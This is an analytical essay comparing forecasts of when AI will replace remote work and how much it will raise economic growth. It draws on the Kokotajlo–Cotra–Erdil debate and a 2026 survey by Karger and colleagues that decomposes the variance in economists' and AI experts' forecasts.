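*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, November 2023) is a written debate between three forecasters who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject: Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy; and Ege Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI. To make sure they disagreed about the same thing, they forecast when AI systems would be "able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". This is a capability milestone, because AI could meet it without anyone losing a job.

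| Forecaster | Median wait in November 2023 | Later view, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | Median for AGI still 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | "Substantially shorter", roughly 7 years |
| Erdil | 40 years | 30 years |

Cotra's figure of seven years is approximate. She said her view had become similar to that of a commenter whose forecast was the geometric mean of her old forecast and Kokotajlo's, and $\sqrt{4 \times 13}$ is about 7.2.

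Erdil's expected wait shrank by ten years even though he had switched to a slightly harder milestone. In 2025 he spoke of automating *any* job that people could in principle do remotely, which includes many jobs that nobody did fully remotely in 2023. By the ordering rule, his date for the original milestone could not be later than his date for the new one, so his opinion may have moved by more than ten years.

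Erdil gave that update in March 2025 in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, an Epoch AI discussion with his colleague Matthew Barnett. Both forecast when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, though they didn't settle whether this meant American or world growth. Erdil expected it in about 35 years and Barnett in 10 to 15.

Erdil gave 35 years for growth, only slightly longer than the 30 years he gave for remote work, so he expected most of the wait to come before the capability exists. Barnett gave 10 to 15 years for the capabilities needed for much faster growth. They seem to have disagreed mainly about when AI would be capable enough, and only a little about how soon 5% growth would follow.

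Barnett was less sure about more extreme growth. Even with a system as good as people at everything, he was only 70–80% confident that the economy would grow by 30% a year. At 75%, explosive growth reaches an even chance only when the capability reaches

$$\frac{0.5}{0.75} \approx 67\%,$$

which explains why his median for explosive growth was about 20 years.

### Whether skill on tests carries over to long, messy work

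Erdil saw no clear trend in what he called agency, the ability to carry out a plan, notice that it is failing and change it. Models had gone from hopeless to excellent at competitive programming in five years, but had improved much more slowly at running ordinary errands. He mentioned a Claude model that took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had read plenty of guides to the game. Barnett had seen an AI agent get stuck in loops on websites, even though it could probably have explained how to use them.

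Erdil's deeper argument is that tasks on which people differ less in ability tend to be harder for machines. He estimates that machines needed a roughly 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software combined to go from the level of a moderate chess player to that of the world champion. This wide range in human ability suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. Almost everyone can manage everyday tasks, which suggests that evolution did optimise those abilities and that they will be harder for machines to match. He acknowledges that there are counterexamples.

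Cotra also worried that language models in 2023 could pick up a new game from instructions but learned far less from experience than a person does. She did not think this would stop AI from transforming society, because developers could train a system directly on the work they cared about most. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, born with the instincts to catch salmon but poor at learning anything else. Erdil expected gaps in such a system's abilities to keep it from replacing most workers.

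One commenter applied the same doubt to software projects that take a skilled person a week. He argued that models lacked long-term memory and could not explore a problem by trial and error. He thought add-on tools would be too rigid to make up for this. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI needed both abilities, but he already saw progress on them and said he would have been "totally wrong about something" if four years passed without much more.

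The three debaters also named a result that would help settle the matter. If an AI system trained on several kinds of video game, but never on a shooting game, could play one decently after about an hour, Erdil would move substantially towards the shorter timelines. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 resembles this result, but the strength of the evidence depends on how similar its training was to those games.

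Other evidence has been mixed. By early 2025, AI was on course to master tests of hour-long technical tasks about twice as fast as Cotra had expected, which was her main reason for shortening her timeline. But she still got almost no use out of AI agents, although she had expected them to book flights and do simple shopping before they could program for an hour.

Erdil cares more about the money companies earn from AI. In 2023 he thought an AI laboratory might reach $30 billion a year in revenue within ten years and that AI might win gold at a mathematics Olympiad within five. Both forecasts soon looked too slow, but only the revenue changed his mind much, because mathematics is a small part of the economy. So two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about which results count as progress towards replacing remote workers.

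### Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

Most very early forecasts assume that AI will help build better AI. Kokotajlo thought that an AI engineer that could work remotely would make OpenAI's research on algorithms about ten times faster. Cotra agreed that this would happen eventually but expected a slower start, because laboratories would have to correct the first such systems and reorganize their work around them.

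Even ten times faster research on algorithms would not speed up AI progress tenfold, because the supply of chips would grow no faster. If a share $s$ of progress comes from algorithms, and only that share accelerates, overall progress becomes

$$10s + (1-s)$$

times as fast. Kokotajlo put the share at roughly one half, which gives 5.5. Erdil thought that algorithms had improved much more slowly than computing power had grown. With a share of one fifth, the result would be 2.8. The formula also assumes that researchers can keep making discoveries without extra computers for their experiments, which is itself in dispute.

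METR more recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, which is lower than either figure. This doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because he was describing a system that fully replaces an engineer. Measuring today's tools doesn't show whether the gains will level off or each advance will speed up the next. Experts who accept such measurements still disagree about how to interpret them. That disagreement motivated the pilot survey in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), which asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect after various hypothetical results.

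In 2023, companies could still increase computing power quickly by spending more. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because it would depend on building new chip factories. She put the chance that AI could replace remote workers before this slowdown at 25%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

This difference in belief is modest, since evidence three times as likely in Kokotajlo's scenario as in the alternatives would move Cotra from 25% to 50%. But a probability of 50% puts the median inside the fast period, while 25% puts it in the slower years that follow. A small disagreement about how much computing power AI needs can therefore put their medians nine years apart.

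### How far to trust a model of AI progress

Erdil gave a 50% chance that he would eventually conclude that a model based on computing power had captured nearly everything that mattered. If he were certain of the model, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it is wrong, he sees no clear route to AGI and expects a very long wait.

Erdil thinks Cotra's approach is as likely as not to be right, and that doubt alone is enough to produce a median of 40 years, 27 years later than hers. Suppose her model gives a 90% chance of success within 40 years. Since he gives the model a 50% chance of being right, this contributes 45 percentage points to his estimate. If he gives success within 40 years a 10% chance when the model is wrong, that adds another five points, for a total of 50%.

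Erdil and Kokotajlo also allow for delays differently. Erdil multiplies his estimate, so ten years might become twenty, because projects usually take longer than people plan. Kokotajlo would do the same for a plan with many steps, but not for a steady trend, since people don't halve the slope of a computing power graph to allow for bad planning. He would instead add about three years. Tests of current AI systems can't resolve this disagreement, but the record of older technology forecasts might help.

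### How the same evidence would change their forecasts

Towards the end of the debate, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario, and after each stage the three forecasters gave their probability of AGI by 2027.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model can also see and use a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. It becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
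| 3. A larger model plays some games well on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. AI roughly doubles the output of AI researchers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the work of AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Converting these probabilities into odds shows how much weight each person gives to the evidence. By stage 4, the odds have grown by a factor of about 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and 7 for Erdil. All three would have learned roughly the same amount from the first four stages, and they differ mainly because they started with different probabilities.

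At stage 5 Erdil's odds grow about 44 times, while the others' double. Much of his increase depends on how he read one sentence in Kokotajlo's scenario. He took AI that was "basically doing all the work by itself" to mean AI that could run an entire laboratory, which he would call AGI. Another participant thought it covered only the technical research, with people still managing. Erdil said that on that reading he might raise his 30% only slightly or not at all. Kokotajlo had written the scenario in a hurry, and the sentence's ambiguity could account for up to 65 percentage points of the increase in Erdil's estimate.

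Kokotajlo later judged in the comments on *AI Timelines* that the world had reached roughly stage 4, a few months behind the scenario. At that stage, he and Erdil would still be 60 points apart by the 2023 figures. OpenAI's automated research intern, which works under human direction, falls well short of stage 5.

They also discussed a more concrete test. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, wanted to know when AI could replace the engineers he would need for his machine-learning experiments. By Kokotajlo's account, he thought this would probably happen within four years, by late 2027, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. If it happened by late 2027, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

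### Disagreement within and between groups

These comparisons support the claim that forecasters disagree more within their professions than between them. That is a weak claim, because individuals almost always differ more than group averages do. Men's heights, for example, vary by more than the difference between the average man and the average woman, but men are still taller on average.

LEAP's samples could also miss a moderate difference between professions. Its mathematics question had about 60 economists and 63 computer scientists. The experts' answers for 2040 had a standard deviation of roughly 35 percentage points, so two groups of about 60 could differ by

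$$2 \times 35 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{60}} \approx 13$$

points through chance alone. The results rule out a large split between economists and computer scientists on this question, but not a difference of ten points.

Sarma and colleagues observed that people who work in the same organisation and study the same trends often reach different conclusions, as Erdil and Barnett did. Barnett expected a wait about a third as long as Erdil's, and they thought Barnett might be as far from Amodei as he was from Erdil. But these debates brought together people known to disagree. Barnett called himself and Erdil the two poles of opinion at Epoch AI, so the gap between them exaggerates the spread among their colleagues.

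Some groups still disagree widely. The public expects much slower progress than the experts do. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI laboratory leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. LEAP includes industry professionals, but not necessarily the people who run the leading laboratories.

The difference between those leaders and the panel is hard to measure because they seldom forecast the same milestone. Even Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast for remote jobs and the panel's 2050 forecast for AGI are not directly comparable. A system could replace the average remote worker without outperforming the top tenth of professionals. Another could beat those professionals at 90% of their tasks but be unable to do the job alone because it fails at the other 10%.

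People who already expect AGI soon have more reason to take a job at a laboratory than a sceptic like Erdil does. So even if the leaders and the panel answered the same question, a gap between their forecasts would not show that working at a laboratory makes people expect AGI sooner.

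## Disagreement that remains about what the same capability would do

Two people may expect the same AI system in the same year and still disagree about what it will do. To measure that disagreement, researchers have to describe a capability, ask both people to assume it exists, and collect their forecasts of its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

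This is the study of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public that Klement summarised. About half of its 52 AI experts worked at companies that develop or apply advanced models, and the rest worked on AI policy, mostly at think tanks. The survey took eight hours on average. Although the researchers paid experts $100 an hour, only about 3% of the 4,866 they invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. Only two of the 69 economists came from a separate list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

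### Three scenarios for 2030

Each respondent read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person about 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | Better than every human freelancer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
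| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit as usual | Prize-worthy novels, plus the film version and the contracts |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, faster, and fix the plumbing |

A capability counts only if AI has it about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. The scenario descriptions leave out how widely people use AI, so a respondent could accept the rapid scenario and still expect most firms to ignore AI for years. As in some LEAP questions, respondents were predicting a panel's verdict, giving the probability that each scenario would be the one experts most often chose at the end of 2030.

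On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They then forecast growth overall and assuming each scenario in turn. The table shows average probabilities and median growth rates.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Yearly growth 2025–2029, overall | Same, if progress is rapid | Yearly growth 2045–2049, overall | Same, if progress is rapid |
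|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall growth forecast of 2.5% is barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years, even though they thought at least moderate progress more likely than not. But the forecast is less sceptical than that comparison suggests, because eight of nine forecasts from government agencies and private institutions put growth in 2025–2029 at about 2%, and the two that extended to 2045–2049 gave 1.3% and 1.6%. Someone who expects an ageing population and falling immigration to slow the economy would forecast 2.5% only if they also expected something else to speed it up.

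Even with rapid progress, no group's median forecast comes near explosive growth. In that scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7% a year in 2045–2049. Davidson put the chance of 30% growth above one third once sufficiently advanced AI exists. His condition differs because the AI could arrive at any time this century, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The AI experts were much more divided than the economists, and a quarter of them forecast growth of 10% or more.

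The groups also disagreed about effects other than growth. Assuming rapid progress, economists expected a median household income of $100,000 in 2050, while AI experts expected $95,000 despite forecasting much faster growth. The AI experts also expected workers to receive a smaller share of output (40%, against the economists' 45%). They nearly agreed about labour force participation, the share of adults who have or are looking for a job, which was 62.6% in 2025. With rapid progress, economists expected it to fall to 55% by 2050, and AI experts expected 54%.

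Superforecasters expected people to use generative AI for 33% of working hours in 2050 if progress was rapid, while economists expected 62%. Both groups were assuming the same scenario, so disagreement about when AI will reach it cannot explain the difference. Although the superforecasters expected less use, they forecast slightly higher growth than the economists, at 4.0% compared with 3.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the respondents' reasons. Economists who expected modest growth mentioned slow adoption, trade wars, and limited supplies of energy and chips. Those with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Some respondents also questioned the measure, because American GDP might not include production in outer space, or the United States might no longer exist.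 Forecasting AI's effects therefore also requires choosing a measure, and two people who both expect a transformed world may give very different growth rates.

Disagreement about policy was a poor guide to disagreement about forecasts. Karger and colleagues found only modest differences between the public's and economists' overall forecasts of growth and participation, although 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee and only 14% of economists did.

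### Dividing up the variance

To find out what the forecasters disagreed about, Karger and colleagues pooled each group's forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance into four parts. Two parts come from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur and about growth within a scenario. The other two come from disagreement between forecasters on the same two questions.

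| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Both are also somewhat unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise.

On average, A and B give rapid progress a 25% chance. Their pooled growth forecast is 7.6% if it happens, closer to A's figure because A gives the scenario more probability. It is 2.24% if it doesn't, so the gap between the scenarios is 5.36 points. Each forecaster's probability is 15 percentage points away from the average of 25%. Their disagreement about which scenario will occur therefore contributes

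$$(5.36 \times 0.15)^2 \approx 0.65$$

to a total variance of about 6.05, or 11%. The same method gives very different results for the economists' real forecasts.

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth in 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% |
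| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 11% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in both columns comes from forecasters' own uncertainty. Disagreement accounts for only 16.4% of the economists' variance, so the range of outcomes would remain wide even if they all agreed. Almost all of that disagreement is about growth within a given scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and much less about how fast AI will progress.

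### Why disagreement about capabilities seems so small

The 0.3% doesn't mean that the economists agreed about AI capabilities. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they thought rapid progress would change growth by only about one percentage point, so even large differences in probability have little effect on their overall forecasts. If two economists gave rapid progress 7% and 20% but agreed on everything else, their growth forecasts would differ by

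$$0.13 \times 1 = 0.13 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Their forecasts of growth *within* the rapid scenario differed by far more. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 percentage points.

Variance also exaggerates the contrast, because it squares every difference. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for more than fifty times as much variance as disagreement about which scenario will occur. In percentage points of growth, the typical differences are roughly 0.6 and 0.08, a ratio of about seven to one, which is still a clear result.

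The result also depends on how much the economists expect rapid AI progress to raise growth. If they all expected it to have no effect, even complete disagreement about whether it will happen would contribute nothing to the variance of their growth forecasts. If they instead thought it would add ten percentage points, the actual spread in the probabilities they assign to it would contribute about a hundred times as much variance as it does now. Disagreement about capabilities therefore accounts for a small share of the variance partly because the economists agree that even very capable AI would have modest economic effects.

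### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Cunningham (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI capabilities will improve, and much less over how quickly people will adopt AI or how well AI services can replace human ones.

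He collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. At first sight they support him. The lowest is from Acemoglu, who assumes that AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years. One of the highest, 18 points, is from Korinek and Suh, who assume that AI automates all work within 20 years. Acemoglu could accept every step of their model and still expect almost no extra growth, because he doesn't expect AI to be that capable.

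But some of these figures are not predictions. Korinek and Suh work out what would follow from complete automation, which doesn't require them to think it likely. The 30-point estimate comes from GATE, an economic model that Erdil and others built at Epoch AI, and Erdil said he did not predict average American growth of 30% a year over the next ten years. Part of the range is therefore definitional, because a forecast of what will happen and a calculation of what would happen under full automation can both be right even when their growth rates are far apart.

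The list also contains disagreements about economics. Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's basic method with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times his result. Some of that difference may concern what AI can do, because the method's inputs include the share of work exposed to AI. The contrast between Goldman Sachs's estimate and GATE is a clearer case. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work and add about 1.5 points to yearly productivity growth, while in GATE growth can reach 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks. The difference between a quarter and 40% seems too small to explain the gap in growth. In GATE, society invests enormous sums in computing power, with an optimum of about $25 trillion in 2025, and whether anyone would invest that much is largely an economic question.

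The variance figures for economists cannot refute Cunningham, because he compares economists with people inside the AI industry. If every economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance and every insider gave it 90%, an analysis of either group alone would find no disagreement about capabilities. Karger and colleagues also report results for the other groups, including one that pools the economists with the AI experts. The table shows the two sources of disagreement as shares of total variance.

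| Group | Growth within a scenario, 2025–2029 | Which scenario, 2025–2029 | Growth within a scenario, 2045–2049 | Which scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 16.1% | 0.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| AI experts | 14.3% | 0.5% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| Economists and AI experts together | 15.5% | 0.4% | 26.3% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10.8% | 0.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% |
| Public | 17.5% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 0.3% |

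Pooling the two expert groups hardly raises the share of disagreement attributed to capabilities, because on average both gave rapid progress almost the same probability. The AI experts' results are less reliable, though. When the researchers pooled the forecasts, they treated growth above 10% as 10%, which hides some of the differences among people who expected the fastest growth. They also discarded 22% of the AI experts' forecasts for 2025–2029, compared with 7% of the economists', because the answers were inconsistent. An answer could be inconsistent if someone gave rapid progress a high probability but stated a narrow overall range for growth, so some of the people who differed most about capabilities may be missing.

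A simpler calculation doesn't use the variance. We can multiply each group's median growth forecast for 2045–2049 in each scenario by the probability the group gave that scenario, then add the results. This gives about 2.6% for economists and 3.7% for AI experts. With the economists' probabilities, the AI experts' figure would fall only to 3.6%. Medians don't combine exactly, and the groups' stated overall forecasts were closer together, at 2.5% and 3.0%. Still, different expectations about AI progress to 2030 explain almost none of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts.

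LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and their answers are even harder to reconcile with Cunningham's claim. The median computer scientist gave rapid progress a 15% chance, less than the median economist's 20%. But assuming it happened, the computer scientists forecast growth of 5% a year for 2025–2029 and the economists 3%. Each group had only about 50 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference nevertheless qualifies the institute's earlier finding that LEAP's professions did not differ systematically, since professions that broadly agree on how capable AI will become may still disagree about what it will do to the economy.

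### How both claims could hold

The survey's AI experts are probably not the insiders Cunningham had in mind. Nearly half of them worked on policy, and the researchers chose the industry respondents at random from engineering and research staff. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would presumably put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 far above 16%.

Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects growth of 3.4% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is about 2.5%. An insider gives rapid progress a 90% chance and expects growth of 10% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't, for an overall forecast of 9.2%. Their forecasts are 6.7 percentage points apart.

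If the economist adopted the insider's probability of rapid progress but kept her own view of its effects, her forecast would rise to 3.3%. Capabilities would then account for 0.8 of the 6.7 points. But if she first adopted his view of the effects, her forecast would rise to 3.5%, because she would still think rapid progress unlikely. Adopting his probability would add the remaining 5.8 points. As with Ann and Ben, the share due to capabilities depends on whose beliefs we start from, because the two disagreements multiply.

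An insider who takes his own view of the effects for granted could therefore say that the dispute is almost entirely about AI capabilities, while an economist who takes hers for granted would say it is mostly about economics. Cunningham makes the stronger claim that forecasters largely agree about the economics, which they don't in this example. His claim would hold only if economists expected close to the insider's growth rate from the system the insider has in mind.

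The survey cannot rule this out, because the insider may be imagining a more powerful system than the rapid scenario describes. Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations about AI. They also suspect that some respondents stayed too close to the historical growth rates displayed prominently beside each question.

The joint essay from the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams gives Cunningham some support, since both teams expect strong AGI to change the world drastically if companies deploy it within a decade. But this agreement assumes deployment, which is much of what they disagree about. Cotra expects much faster adoption than Kapoor and Narayanan do, so even if they all agreed on when companies would build the system, they would disagree about the years that followed.

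### Whether everyone assumed the same capability

Asking people to assume a scenario removes definitional differences only if they all understand it the same way, and Karger and colleagues warn that their respondents may not have. The rapid scenario combines progress in research, creative work and robotics, and respondents were told that progress might be uneven. One economist may have imagined highly capable software but clumsy robots, while another may have imagined machines that could also staff every warehouse and care home. If they forecast growth of 3% and 6%, the analysis counts the difference as a disagreement about effects, even though they might agree about what each kind of AI would do.

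Two respondents can also read the description the same way and still have different systems in mind. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so it includes both AI that only just outperforms the best freelance programmers and superintelligence.

Karger and colleagues think these problems had little effect, because they found from respondents' written reasons that people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This is only partly reassuring, because people can depart in the same direction by very different amounts, and growth depends heavily on whether robots are slightly worse than described or barely useful.

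The forecast periods make it more likely that people assumed different capabilities. The scenarios describe the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers only the years up to the beginning of 2030, so AI that arrived in the last few months of the scenario would not affect it. The second forecast covers 2045–2049, and the survey did not specify what AI would be able to do by then. One economist expected all three scenarios to lead to the same AI capabilities by 2050, with rapid progress only getting there sooner. An economist who instead expected rapid progress to continue for another 15 years would assume a much more powerful system in 2045, and part of the two economists' disagreement about growth would be about capabilities.

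The researchers also combined the slow and moderate scenarios in the variance analysis, because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast. Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress: a quarter of them put it below 17%, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. When one economist expected slow progress and another moderate progress, the analysis counted the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement *within* a scenario.

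We can estimate roughly how much this matters. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. If their probabilities typically differed from the average by about 30 percentage points, the effect on growth is

$$0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.18 \text{ percentage points,}$$

or about 1.5% of the total variance. That is five times the published figure for disagreement about capabilities, but it is still far below 16.1%. For capabilities to matter as much as effects, about half of the 16.1% would have to come from respondents who had assumed different capabilities. Different readings of the scenarios might account for that much, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

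Some of the disagreement within scenarios has nothing to do with AI. Suppose two economists agree that rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth. One expects 1.5% growth without it, because of low immigration and trade wars, and the other expects 2.5%. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario are therefore 2.5% and 3.5%. The analysis correctly counts this difference as disagreement about growth given the same AI, but it isn't disagreement about what AI does.

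Subtracting each group's forecast for slow progress from its forecast for rapid progress removes most of this problem. For 2045–2049, the economists' medians were 2.0% with slow progress and 3.5% with rapid progress, a difference of 1.5 points. The AI experts' medians were 2.6% and 5.3%, a difference of 2.7 points. The groups' rapid-progress forecasts were 1.8 points apart, and about 1.2 points of that remain after the subtraction. The other 0.6 points are the gap between their forecasts for the slow scenario, in which AI writes respectable short stories and loads the dishwasher in some homes.
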